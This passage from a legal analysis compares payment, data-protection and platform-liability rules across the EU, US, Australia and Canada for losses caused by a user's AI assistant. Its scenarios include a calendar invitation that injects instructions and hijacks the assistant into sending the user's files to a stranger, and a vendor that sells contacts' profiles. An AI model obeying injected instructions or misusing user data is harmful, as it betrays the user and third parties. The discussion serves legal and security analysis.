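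All of this assumes that the vendor is licensed. Ashurst asks whether a company whose agent helps to start payments needs a licence as a payment initiation service. An assistant that opens Ana's banking app and imitates her taps may never identify itself to the bank. If its vendor were unlicensed, she could still claim a refund of an unauthorised payment, but the vendor would not have to carry insurance. The bank could also argue more plausibly that she had been grossly negligent in letting unlicensed software use her login. The directive gives the bank a claim against any "intermediary" responsible for the loss, which might include an unlicensed vendor, but it does not define the word.

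### The successor regulation is almost law

The EU is replacing most of these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, and Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation in May 2026 by 50 votes to 2 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The member states adopted it on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. Parliament still has to vote at second reading, and the committee's chair said she would recommend accepting the text unchanged (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026).

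Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, and the rules on checking the payee's name will apply after 27 months. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) estimated that the rules would start to apply in the first half of 2028, but it assumed adoption in spring 2026. The end of 2028 now looks more likely, so PSD2 will govern roughly the first two years of payments by rival assistants on Android.

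The agreed text of the regulation, which the Council of the European Union (2026) circulated in April, would help Ana with proof. PSD2 makes the payment company prove that a disputed payment was *authenticated*, while the regulation would make it prove that the payment was *authorised*. Even strong authentication would not necessarily be enough to prove this. Under the text, a payment is also not authorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the user's consent. That rule covers a stranger who hijacks an assistant fairly well, but it less clearly covers an honest assistant that had general permission to pay and chose badly.

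A less prominent rule, on checking the payee, may help Ana more. Banks must compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the payer if they do not match. The wrong Marta's name matches her account number, so Ana would get no warning. But a 2024 EU regulation on instant payments, which the new text incorporates, requires a payment initiation service that supplies the payee's details itself to ensure they are correct. If it fails and the payment goes wrong as a result, the bank must refund the customer and the service must compensate the bank. A court would have to decide whether "correct" means the details match each other or belong to the person Ana meant to pay. The recital on this point supports the second reading, because it refers to identifying the payee whom the payer *intends* to pay.

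Banks would also have to offer spending limits and refuse any order above them. An increase requested remotely would take effect after four hours unless the customer had changed that delay. A €500 limit would have stopped the payment to the wrong Marta. The limits may differ by means of payment and payment instrument, but the text does not provide for a separate limit for each outside service. Ana might therefore have to restrict her own transfers to restrict her assistant's.

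Banks must refund a payment that the customer never consented to, but they may not ask her beforehand whether she has consented to the outside service. This puts them in an awkward position. The regulation forbids such checks because some banks might use them to obstruct competitors. A bank that has objective reasons to suspect a payment is fraudulent must still suspend it, and if it fails to do so, the customer bears no loss unless she committed the fraud herself. But under the regulation an order is not suspicious merely because it is unusual, and nothing about an €800 payment to a friend on a trusted list suggests fraud anyway.

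The new text also covers data that have already been shared. Customers would get a dashboard at their bank listing every continuing permission. When a customer withdraws a permission, she has 48 hours to change her mind. The outside service must then stop using the data and delete them, unless she explicitly lets it keep them. Google's account page can only cut off future access. A vendor that secretly sells profiles might ignore the duty to delete, but it would risk its licence.

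The regulation extends refunds to some payments that a customer was tricked into authorising, but only when the fraudster posed as the customer's bank. Legislators rejected a general refund for fraud victims as too expensive and likely to make customers careless. If a stranger tricks Ana's assistant instead of Ana, she has to rely on the rules for unauthorised payments.

### Releasing the sender when the data leave

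Data protection authorities took a very different approach to the GDPR's right to data portability, which lets people have their data sent from one company to another. In April 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the body in which the EU's national regulators then cooperated, adopted guidelines known as WP242. Under these guidelines, a company that answers a portability request is not responsible for what the recipient does with the data, because the user chose the recipient.

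The sender remains responsible for its own part of the transfer. It must check who is asking, send only the data the person wants to transfer, and deliver them securely to the right destination. The recipient becomes a controller in its own right and must not keep more data than its service needs.

WP242 also lets a user like Ana take her contacts' data along with her mailbox for personal use. But the recipient may not use that data for its own purposes, such as marketing to the contacts or profiling them without their knowledge. The vendor in variant A does that. The guidelines hold only the vendor responsible, which seems a fair result for Google, but the contacts can then only bring a claim against a small company they have never heard of.

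The WP242 guidelines do not bind courts, and they address copies of data rather than a continuing power to act. Moving photos to another service takes one transfer, whereas Ana's assistant returns to her mailbox every few minutes. The Canadian Court of Appeal faulted Facebook largely for what it failed to do while an app still had access, and WP242 does not really address that period. The DMA has since given users of gatekeepers continuous portability, and European regulators published draft joint guidelines on it in 2025.

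The US Department of Health and Human Services reached a similar result for medical records. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, gives patients a right to their records. In 2019 guidance, the department said that a hospital that sends records to an app at a patient's request is not liable under HIPAA for what the app does afterwards, even if the app suffers a data breach. This applies when the patient chose the app and it does not work on the hospital's behalf.

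In exchange for this release, the hospital may not withhold the records because it distrusts what an app will do with them, though it may warn the patient about the app. Once the app has the records, HIPAA usually stops protecting them, since it covers health providers, insurers and their contractors but not ordinary apps. The FTC has partly filled this gap. In 2023 it obtained a $1.5 million penalty from GoodRx, a company that sells drug discounts, for sharing users' health information with advertisers and failing to tell the users.

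The release doesn't cover an app that the hospital supplies, or that somebody else supplies on its behalf. The app's maker is then the hospital's contractor, so the hospital can be liable for the app's misuse. This test depends on commercial ties, so a court doesn't have to decide how carefully the hospital vetted anybody. If the same test applied to phones, Google would not be responsible for an assistant that Ana found and installed herself. It might be responsible if it had paid the vendor to run a service for Android users. The test would be harder to apply to an assistant that Google only listed in its app store.

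### Australia's immunity for companies that comply

Australia's Consumer Data Right, enacted in 2019, requires banks, and later energy companies, to share a customer's data with an accredited recipient when the customer asks. Under section 56GC of the Competition and Consumer Act, nobody can bring a civil or criminal action against a data holder for sharing data in good faith and in compliance with the law and its rules.

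This protection is stronger than WP242 because it binds the courts, but it covers only companies that comply with the rules in good faith. A bank that sends the wrong customer's file has not complied, so it has no protection. The good-faith requirement could also matter in variant A, if a bank has convincing evidence that a recipient is selling profiles but keeps sending it data. The rules let a data holder refuse a request when it considers this necessary to prevent physical, psychological or financial harm, or has reasonable grounds to fear for the security of its systems. A victim could argue that a bank which knew of the abuse and had a right to refuse was no longer acting in good faith. The argument has some force, but the bank could reply that the rules permitted it to refuse without requiring it to.

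In Australia, the victim is meant to seek compensation from the recipient. The competition regulator accredits recipients, which must have adequate insurance or a comparable guarantee, as the EU requires for payment services. People who suffer loss because a recipient broke the privacy safeguards can sue it for damages, but nobody has to pay them while the parties argue about fault.

### Registered agents under the ACCESS Act

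The legislative design closest to an AI assistant is in the ACCESS Act, which Senators Mark Warner, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2019 and Congress has never passed. The bill would have required communications platforms with more than 100 million monthly users in the United States to open an interface to "custodial third-party agents", companies that a user authorises to manage her content, settings and online interactions on the same terms as she does.

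Such an agent would have to register with the FTC before receiving access. It would have to protect the user's data and could not use the data for its own commercial benefit. It also could not manage the user's account in a way that benefited itself to the user's detriment, caused the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or went against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The FTC could deregister an agent that broke these duties. A platform could refuse access to an unregistered agent or one that repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity.

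These duties resemble those of a trustee, and they would cover all three variants of Ana's case if her mail and payments were on such a platform. Selling profiles is a commercial use of her data. Paying the wrong Marta goes against her directions, even if nobody was careless. Letting an invitation take control of the assistant would probably count as a failure to protect her data. But the bill does not provide for a refund or require insurance, and most of the duties are owed to the user, so her contacts would gain little. The word "repeatedly" is also a problem for a platform that wants to cut the agent off the same day as a single serious hijacking.

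### The American open-banking rule, written and then suspended

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, entitles consumers to the data their banks hold about them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) turned this into detailed duties in October 2024. Banks would have to share account data, including the details needed to start a payment, with companies the customer had authorised. Those companies could use the data only as far as reasonably necessary for the service she requested, and would need her to renew her permission every year.

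The CFPB rule gave banks more room to refuse access than PSD2 does. A bank could turn a company away over a risk-management concern if the refusal was reasonable. To be reasonable, the refusal had to address a specific risk the bank knew about, such as poor data security, and the bank had to apply the same standard to everyone. PSD2 requires evidence about unauthorised or fraudulent access by the service, whereas the CFPB rule would have let a bank refuse access before anything had gone wrong.

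The bureau declined to create a new division of liability between banks and outside companies and left this to existing law and private contracts. US rules on electronic payments make banks refund unauthorised transfers, but the official commentary makes an exception for transfers by a person to whom the customer has given access to her account. If that person exceeds the authority she gave, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The drafters had relatives and colleagues in mind, but the exception could also cover a company that runs an assistant, because a company is a legal person. If Ana were in the US, she could easily lose the €800 that she has a fair chance of recovering in Europe. Banks also see unsettled questions here, and the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments*, which follows a symposium in autumn 2025, includes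 a chapter on what existing law covers and where it has gaps.

Banks sued on the day the bureau issued its rule. In May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, told the court that the rule was unlawful, and that summer it began rewriting the rule. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the existing rule until the rewrite was finished.

### How the rules compare

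| Rule | Who pays the victim first | Who bears the loss in the end | May the incumbent refuse a risky entrant? | If the entrant is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSD2 (EU payments) | The customer's bank, by the next business day | The payment service if its part failed, otherwise usually the bank | Only on evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access by that service | The insurer pays, then the bank |
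| WP242 (EU data portability) | Nobody automatically | The recipient | No, though it must check identity and secure the transfer | The victim bears the loss |
| US health department guidance | Nobody automatically | The app, or possibly the hospital if the app works on its behalf | No | The patient bears the loss |
| Consumer Data Right (Australia) | The recipient, once the victim has proved a claim | The recipient or its insurer | Yes, to prevent harm or protect its systems | The insurer pays, then the victim bears the loss |
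| ACCESS Act (US bill) | Nobody automatically | Left to other law | Yes, if the agent is unregistered or repeatedly facilitates fraud | The user bears the loss |
| Section 1033 rule (US, not enforced) | The bank, for transfers that count as unauthorised | Left to other law and contracts | Yes, for a specific known risk | The bank if it owed a refund, otherwise the customer |

Only the payment rules reliably protect a customer from an insolvent newcomer, which they can do because a payment is easy to reverse. The bank knows the amount, has the money and can restore the account. In variant A, Ana's contacts have lost control of private messages. A law could make Google pay them a fixed sum quickly, but somebody would have to set the amount, and no payment would make the messages private again. The European payment model therefore works much better for the €800 than for the sold profiles.

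Liability, like Google's power to certify assistants, affects how incumbents treat newcomers. A bank that must pay first has a reason to obstruct outside services, so the EU restricts when it can refuse them access. A hospital that HIPAA releases from liability has little reason to check whether an app is selling records. Recital 76 of the text from the Council of the European Union takes a sensible middle course by making each payment company responsible for the parts of the transaction it controls. For a phone, that might mean that Google is responsible for the tokens it issues and the vendor for what its assistant does with them.

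### Evidence on losses and disputes

Nobody seems to have good public figures on how often outside services cause losses under these rules, or on how often banks recover their refunds. EU legislators acknowledge in the new payment regulation that they lack the data to measure even how many people use open banking. Joint reports on payment fraud by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank have found that customers bear most of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers, largely because fraudsters persuade them to authorise the payment. This shows that who bears a loss often depends on whether the payment counts as "unauthorised", since customers usually get no refund for payments they authorised. The figures cover transfers of all kinds, so they are not evidence that outside services are dangerous.

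The documented disputes are mostly about access. Outside payment services regularly complain to regulators that banks obstruct them, and the European Banking Authority published an opinion on such obstacles in June 2020. Six years later, legislators found that unjustified obstacles still hampered open banking and included a list of prohibited obstacles in the new text. In Australia, National Australia Bank paid penalties of A$751,200 in 2025 after the competition regulator alleged that it had shared inaccurate credit-limit data.

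The Australian immunity has barely been tested. A review for the Australian Banking Association found that only 0.31% of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023. With so few users, there may have been little misuse to sue over, so the low number of disputes is almost no guide to what would happen if millions of people gave an assistant the same access.

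## European courts on data controllers and hosts, 2018 to 2026

Ana may get her €800 back under the payment rules, but those rules provide no remedy for the friends whose messages the vendor turned into profiles in variant A. In the EU, those friends would have to seek compensation under the GDPR, which allows it when a company's unlawful use of personal data harms someone. Which companies they can claim from depends on which ones count as controllers. Since 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, has repeatedly widened that group.

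### Joint control, from a fan page to a "Like" button

Under the GDPR, a controller is whoever determines the "purposes and means" of processing, and the Court reads this definition broadly to protect the people the data are about. Anyone who influences the processing for their own purposes, and so helps determine why and how it happens, may be a controller. Parties can be joint controllers without deciding anything together, as long as their separate decisions complement each other and each has a tangible effect.

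The Court worked this out in three cases under the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. In the first, Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, advertised its courses on a Facebook fan page. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about its audience, and neither told the visitors. In 2011, the regional data protection authority ordered the company to take the page down. The company objected that it had no control over Facebook's cookies.

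In June 2018 the Court held that the company was a joint controller. The company had given Facebook the opportunity to place the cookies by opening the page, and it could choose which kinds of visitors the statistics described. The Court did not think it mattered that the company never saw anyone's personal data. IPPT's *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), a case note, stresses that using somebody else's platform does not exempt a company from its data protection duties. The Court's press release, *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), adds that the authority could act against both the company and Facebook's local subsidiary.

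A month later the Court decided a case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland, who took notes on the people they visited door to door, including their religious beliefs and family circumstances. The religious community said it neither asked for the notes nor saw them. The Court still held it jointly responsible with its members, because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching for which they took the notes.

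The third case, *Fashion ID* (2019), set a limit. Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which made each visitor's browser send data to Facebook, even if the visitor never clicked the button and had no Facebook account. 5RB's *Fashion ID GmbH & Co KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* explains that the shop had a "decisive influence" because the transmission could not have occurred without the button. The shop also benefited because the button made its goods more visible on Facebook.

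But the CJEU held the shop responsible only for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook, not for what Facebook did with them later. Panopticon's *Fashionably late* (2019), a barristers' commentary, notes that the shop's duties to inform visitors and obtain consent also covered only the transmission. Arthur Cox's *The perils of plug-ins for website operators* points out that the shop still had to explain the transfer to its visitors, even though it could not control what their browsers sent or what Facebook did with it.

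This limit would keep Google from being responsible for everything a vendor later does on its own servers. It resembles the Canadian appeal court's view that Facebook's duty to safeguard data concerned Facebook's own handling of that data.

### What a victim can claim under Article 82

Article 82 of the GDPR covers both financial loss and non-material damage, such as distress. Any controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the damage it causes. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. Either is exempt if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. If several companies are involved in the same processing and none can prove this, each is liable for all of the damage, and a company that pays in full can recover the others' shares from them.

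Suppose a court puts Ana's damage at €3,000 and finds the vendor 70% responsible, the model developer 20% and Google 10%. Ana can collect the full €3,000 from Google, which can then claim €2,100 from the vendor and €600 from the developer. If the vendor is bankrupt, Google bears €2,400 of the loss despite being 10% responsible, because Article 82 does not divide the vendor's unpaid share between Google and the developer.

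A victim first has to prove an infringement, actual damage and a causal link between them. The CJEU held in 2023 that an infringement alone is not enough, though the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested damages of about €100 for loss of control over one's data alone, in a case where strangers had abused Facebook's contact-import tool to match phone numbers with profiles.

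Few of Ana's friends would go to court for €100. But if a vendor had 10,000 customers and sold the details of 300 different contacts from each, the claims could total €300 million, far more than a small company could pay.

Fault is harder to establish for a fine than for compensation. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators cooperate, published draft guidelines on fines in September 2026. Under them, a regulator must first establish which party the breached provision binds, and may fine that party only if it acted intentionally or negligently. In a compensation claim, the Court presumes fault and the company has to disprove it. Google could therefore owe Ana her whole loss in a case where no regulator would fine it.

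### When a host is not liable

Platform operators have long relied on the hosting exemption in the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. A host lost this protection if it knew that material was illegal and did not quickly remove it or block access to it. In a claim for damages, the same applied if the host was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Member states could not require hosts to monitor everything they stored, but a court could order a host to end a particular infringement.

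The exemption was meant for services whose role is technical, automatic and passive. A company that knows and controls what it publishes cannot use the exemption, and in 2014 the Court refused it to a newspaper publisher for the online edition of its own paper. American platform immunity does not generally depend on what the platform knows.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which became fully applicable in February 2024, carried over the European exemption for hosts. Linklaters' *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms* mentions one addition, a "good Samaritan" provision that says a host does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal material.

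Google is plausibly a host in several parts of Ana's case. It stores her mail and calendar at her request. If the vendor distributes its assistant through Google's app store, Google also stores the app and its description at the vendor's request. The operating system is different, because Android stores nothing for anybody when it lets an assistant tap a button in Ana's banking app. The DSA also exempts "mere conduits", which transmit information over a communication network or provide access to one, but that does not describe software passing commands between two programs on one phone.

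The hosting exemption is also a poor fit for the interface through which the assistant reads Ana's mail. The exemption covers liability for illegal information that a host stores, and Ana's mail is not illegal. Her friends' complaint is that Google gave it to somebody who misused it. The CJEU does not appear to have ruled on this, but the argument that the exemption covers Google's decision to issue a token looks weak.

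Google could not then rely on the exemption to defeat a claim, though a claimant would still have to identify a duty that Google broke. The ban on general monitoring protects the same intermediary services as the exemption, so it might not stop a legislature from ordering Google to monitor what assistants do on Android.

### The false advertisement in *Russmedia*

On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian online marketplace owned by Russmedia. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her telephone number and photographs of her used without her consent. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it, and it stayed online there.

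The woman sued Russmedia, and a court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000. A second court reversed the award in a standard application of the hosting exemption, because Russmedia had only hosted the advertisement, had no duty to check it in advance and had removed it quickly. The woman appealed again, and the Court of Appeal in Cluj asked the CJEU whether the exemption could protect Russmedia from duties under the GDPR.

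On 2 December 2025, the CJEU held in *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* that an online marketplace could not use the e-Commerce Directive's hosting exemption to avoid liability for breaching the GDPR. An anonymous stranger had written the advertisement and Russmedia had known nothing about it, so the Court accepted that the stranger was the main controller. But it found that Russmedia was a controller too. Russmedia's terms allowed it to copy, distribute, translate and modify advertisements and pass them to partners, so it was publishing them partly for its own commercial purposes. It also helped to determine the means of publication by providing the marketplace. A marketplace that sets the headings under which advertisements appear, how long they run and how it ranks them has a decisive influence on how widely the data spread.

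The Court considered it irrelevant that Russmedia did not share the stranger's wish to harm the woman, because the purpose that counted was making the advertisement available to the public. It added that Russmedia had made such abuse easier by accepting anonymous advertisements.

As a joint controller, a marketplace like Russmedia must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before it publishes them. Sensitive data includes information about a person's health, beliefs or sex life, even if the information is false. Before publication, the marketplace must then verify that the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can prove that the person has explicitly consented or that another exception in the GDPR applies. According to the Court's press release, *Data protection* (2025), the marketplace must also try to prevent other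 websites from copying such advertisements. But copies do not by themselves prove that its security was inadequate, and the marketplace may show that it did what was technically reasonable.

The two laws seemed to conflict over whether the exemption covers data protection breaches. The e-Commerce Directive excludes questions covered by data protection law, while the GDPR applies "without prejudice" to the directive's rules on hosts. The Court reconciled them by limiting the exemption to other kinds of liability. A marketplace can still invoke it when a user sells counterfeit handbags, for example, but not when the marketplace breaches its own duties as a controller.

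The Court also denied that these duties amount to general monitoring, but gave hardly any reasons. This is the least convincing part of the judgment, since a marketplace must examine every advertisement to find the sensitive ones.

Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had proposed nearly the opposite. He regarded Russmedia as a processor that handled the data in advertisements on its advertisers' behalf, and would have let it keep the exemption as long as it remained neutral. He agreed with the Court that Russmedia had to check who its advertisers were. His view would help a platform operator that supplies infrastructure for someone else's purposes, which is probably how Google would describe its role in Ana's case.

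Lawyers disagree about how widely the judgment applies. Woods (2025), a law professor, reports that some commentators think it reshapes the duties of online services in the EU, while others doubt that its points apply to other situations. Linklaters expects the same result under the DSA, despite slightly different wording, and thinks the reasoning could extend from advertisements to ordinary users' posts. Collyer Bristow's *A Wake-Up Call for Platform Providers* (2026) says the judgment means that platforms may be jointly liable with their users. Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* questions whether small companies, or platforms with very many advertisements, can realistically carry out the checks.

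The EDPB adopted the final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* on 17 September 2026. According to LexBlog's summary, the 2025 draft kept the familiar test, under which an online intermediary is a controller if it determines the purposes and means of processing, and a processor if it follows a controller's instructions. That draft came out before *Russmedia*. The final guidelines include a section on the duties of marketplaces for advertisements that contain personal data, but no chapter on operating systems or AI agents.

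According to the EDPB's report on its consultation, the guidelines give the DSA and the GDPR equal rank and require regulators to read them together. The exemption still does not apply to data protection claims, because the DSA also leaves data protection law untouched. Under the guidelines, a host's legitimate interests may justify processing personal data to look for illegal content voluntarily. Google could rely on this if it scanned calendar invitations for hidden instructions to assistants.

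### Who controls the data that Ana's assistant reads?

Regulators have so far applied the existing roles to AI agents rather than creating new ones. The AEPD, the Spanish authority, recommends asking which role each organisation would have if people did the same work without an agent. For instance, an insurer that received data from a company's staff and made its own decisions about the data was a separate controller, and it remains one when an agent sends the data. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the underlying distinction is between execution, which the agent can take over, and responsibility, which stays with whoever determines the purposes and essential means of the processing.

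But the British regulator, the ICO, expects the roles to become harder to determine when several vendors supply parts of the same agent, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* links this difficulty to agents' ability to act on personal data with little or no human intervention.

Ana's position is fairly clear, because the preamble to the GDPR lists correspondence and keeping addresses among the household activities it exempts. The Jehovah's Witnesses could not use this exemption, because their preaching extended beyond their private lives. Ana would lose it too if she let holiday flats as a business and the assistant answered her guests. She would then be a controller and owe the guests the usual duties. She has no such duties as long as the assistant only sorts her private mail and pays her back for a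 shared holiday, and she keeps her rights against the companies either way.

The vendor is probably a controller, even when it is honest. It might argue that it is only Ana's processor, because the AEPD regards the supplier as the processor when an organisation buys an entire agent as a service. The preamble leaves some room for this argument, since under it the GDPR still applies to "controllers or processors" that provide the means for household activities. But Ana does not decide which parts of her mail go to the model, how long the assistant remembers them or which other companies receive them. The EDPB's general guidelines on controllers classify such choices as essential means, which are for a controller to determine.

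A controller may not process sensitive data, such as details of someone's health, unless an exception applies. A friend may write to Ana about a miscarriage or depression without having consented to any processing. If courts applied the rule literally, even an assistant that misused nothing might break the law by opening an ordinary mailbox.

The CJEU avoided a similar result for search engines in 2019. It held that the ban applied to them only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice meant when somebody asked them to remove a link. A court could treat assistants the same way, although *Russmedia* points towards a stricter rule because it required checks before publication.

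The model developer is the vendor's processor unless it also uses the text for its own purposes. The AEPD counts both retraining and security as such purposes, so a developer that keeps logs to detect abuse could be a controller for those logs. The AEPD accepts that such uses may be lawful. If the model runs on Ana's phone, the developer receives no data and is probably neither processor nor controller.

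Google is already a controller for much of the data in Ana's account, and it might also become a joint controller with the vendor for the transfer to the assistant. The transfer could not happen without Google's interface, just as the data could not have reached Facebook without Fashion ID's button. Google also sets the scopes and designs the consent screen. Together, these give Google at least as much influence over the means of processing as the education company had over its fan page.

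The Court's test for joint control requires influence over the processing "for his or her own purposes". Wirtschaftsakademie gained the statistics it had sought, Fashion ID the publicity and Russmedia the advertising business. A gatekeeper such as Google that is under an access order helps a competitor because it has to, not for a purpose of its own. Compelled access is therefore a much weaker basis for joint control than a voluntary partnership. The case for joint control could become stronger if Google charged a commission on assistants' subscriptions, or used records of what the assistants do to improve Gemini.

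European regulators have taken a similar view of another access duty. In May 2026 the chair of the EDPB welcomed the fact that, under a proposed DMA measure, Google's parent company and the rival search engines receiving its search data would be separate controllers (Talus, 2026). Each would have to comply fully with the GDPR for its own processing. She was discussing search data and stressed that specific context, so her comments do not settle the question for Android.

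### Variant A: the profiles

The vendor is the only controller for the sale of the profiles. The contacts can claim compensation from it, and so can Ana if the profiles contain her data. If the model developer produced the profiles on the vendor's instructions without knowing what they were for, it would normally be a processor that had broken no duty of its own.

Under *Fashion ID*, Google is not responsible for the sale even if it was a joint controller for the transfer. The contacts would need to show that Google had broken one of its own duties and that the breach had contributed to their loss. Issuing an overly broad token or ignoring credible reports of abuse might be such a breach.

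Even then, it is unclear whether Google would owe the contacts compensation for their whole loss. The rule that each company owes the whole amount applies to companies involved in "the same processing". The contacts would argue that the transfer and the sale belong together, because the vendor read the mail in order to sell it. Google would reply that the Court treats each operation in a chain separately, and *Russmedia* repeats that courts must do so when they assess each company's responsibility. Google probably has the better argument. If so, and the vendor were bankrupt, the contacts would recover from Google only the part of their loss that its own breach had caused.

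In *Russmedia*, the Court based the duty to check advertisements on the particular danger of publication, which makes data available to anybody and almost impossible to recall. A transfer to one identified company, at the user's request, carries less risk, so the judgment offers little support for a broader claim, even though Google knows that mailboxes contain sensitive data. Applied literally, the duty would also require Google to read all of Ana's mail to decide which messages her assistant may read, which would be unlikely to improve her friends' privacy.

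### Variant B: the invitation

The stranger who hijacked Ana's assistant is a controller for the stolen files, but the vendor is the one she can find to sue. The vendor will argue that a criminal caused the damage. The CJEU addressed that defence in 2023, in a case about hackers who stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The Court held that a controller does not escape liability merely because an outsider committed the attack, and must prove that it was in no way responsible. The Court also held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

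The vendor would therefore have to show that its security was appropriate to the risk. That would be difficult if its assistant could read invitations from strangers, open Ana's files and send them to a new address without asking her. The AEPD's guide lists prompt injection as a known threat and describes controls against it, including human approval for consequential actions and limits on the services an agent can contact. The GDPR does not require perfect security, so a vendor that used such controls and was still compromised by a new technique would have a real defence, and Ana might then be unable to recover compensation from anyone.

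The model developer also has a security duty, because the GDPR's security rules bind processors as well as controllers. Ana could argue that a model that obeys instructions in an invitation is insecure. The developer would reply that its service only returned text and that the vendor's software sent the files. A court would have to decide whether resistance to prompt injection is part of the security of the processing or a quality of the product. If it is part of security, Ana could seek compensation from the developer under Article 82. Otherwise, she would have to rely on contract and product liability law.

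Google is both the host of the invitation and the data controller for Ana's account. As host, it is not liable for the stranger's text until it learns of it. As controller, it must keep her files secure, and after *Russmedia* it cannot use the hosting exemption as a defence to a breach of that duty. It is unclear whether Google breached the duty, because the files left through access that Ana had approved and the law required. Her case would be much stronger if Google filtered malicious invitations for Gemini but passed them unfiltered to other companies' assistants.

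### Does joint control make anyone more careful?

Before the *Fashion ID* judgment, Advocate General Michal Bobek warned the CJEU that it was defining joint control too broadly. If making the processing possible were enough, he argued, the internet provider would be a joint controller, and perhaps the electricity company too. He also thought making everybody responsible would weaken protection, because the party really in control could hide behind the others.

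Variant B shows how this could happen. The vendor might expect the developer to train the model to ignore instructions in invitations. The developer might expect the vendor to check every action before carrying it out, and Google might expect both to have dealt with the problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this the problem of many hands. The paper is about the EU's AI Act rather than the GDPR, but its observation that agents widen the information gaps between the companies involved also applies here.

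The Court's main reply was to divide the processing into stages. A party is responsible only for operations whose purposes and means it helps to determine, so a company that merely supplies the electricity is not responsible. The Court has also said repeatedly that joint responsibility need not be equal. This approach works well for fines and orders, which a regulator can direct at the company that broke a particular rule, but less well for compensation, because a company with a small share of the fault may still owe the victim the full amount.

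Defenders of joint liability see that as an advantage. A company that may have to pay for its partners' mistakes has a reason to choose them carefully, inspect their security and insist on insurance. Each company must also prove that it was not responsible, so doing nothing and blaming the others is risky. Facebook's response to the fan page judgment gives this argument some support. Within about three months, it published terms accepting primary responsibility for the visitor statistics.

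The dispute over Wirtschaftsakademie's page continued in the German courts until 2021, ten years after the original order. In 2023 Germany's federal data protection commissioner told the government's press office to close its Facebook page on similar grounds, but in 2025 an administrative court in Cologne ruled at first instance that the office was not jointly responsible for Facebook's cookies. If courts still disagree about how to treat the facts of the leading case, a small vendor can hardly predict its share of responsibility for a hijacking.

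Bobek's objection is stronger when access is compulsory, because the argument for joint liability assumes that a company can choose its partners. Even *Russmedia* relies on the marketplace's power to refuse an advertisement.

Under the GDPR, joint controllers normally divide their duties by agreement, but EU or national law can divide them instead, an option that the disputes over fan pages and buttons never needed. Legislators could specify which company must secure the tokens, test the assistant, warn the users and delete the data. A victim could still claim the whole loss from any joint controller at fault, but the companies would have a clearer basis for recovering money from one another, and it would be harder for each to assume that another was handling the problem.

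## American courts on platform immunity and access by agents, 2016 to 2026

If Ana and her friends lived in California, they could not use the GDPR, and Google would have a much stronger defence than it has in Europe. Section 230, a federal statute, protects online services from most claims about what other people put on them. American platforms are also mostly free to refuse outside software, since Congress never passed the ACCESS Act and a court has barred enforcement of the open-banking rule. In August 2026, however, a federal appeals court made it harder for platforms to enforce a refusal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law, when the software is an AI agent working for a customer.

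### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, a year after a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post. The court based its ruling on Prodigy's moderation of its message boards, so a service that moderated nothing would have been safer. Section 230 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. To claim this immunity, a defendant must show that it runs such a service, that the claim treats it as a publisher, and that the information came from another party. American courts have held since 1997 that a service keeps this immunity even after a victim complains, whereas it can lose the European hosting exemption.

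Apple used Section 230 as a defence in *Diep v. Apple*. Hadona Diep had downloaded Toast Plus from Apple's App Store, believing it was a genuine cryptocurrency wallet, but the app was built to steal cryptocurrency. She and other users sued Apple, which reviews apps before admitting them to the store. In March 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that Section 230 barred most of their claims because choosing which apps to carry is a publisher's work. Section 230 did not bar the consumer protection claims, which concerned Apple's own statements that its store was safe, but the court dismissed them because the plaintiffs had not described the alleged deception in enough detail. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels.

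Suppose Ana had found her assistant in Google's app store and the assistant's vendor then sold profiles of her contacts, as in variant A. A claim that Google should have screened the vendor better would very likely fail under *Diep*. In Canada, however, the Court of Appeal faulted Facebook for that kind of poor screening. Section 230 immunity doesn't depend on whether a law forced Google to admit the assistant. It covers a platform that could have refused and didn't, so a platform that had no choice hardly needs a special rule.

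### Promises, designs and transactions

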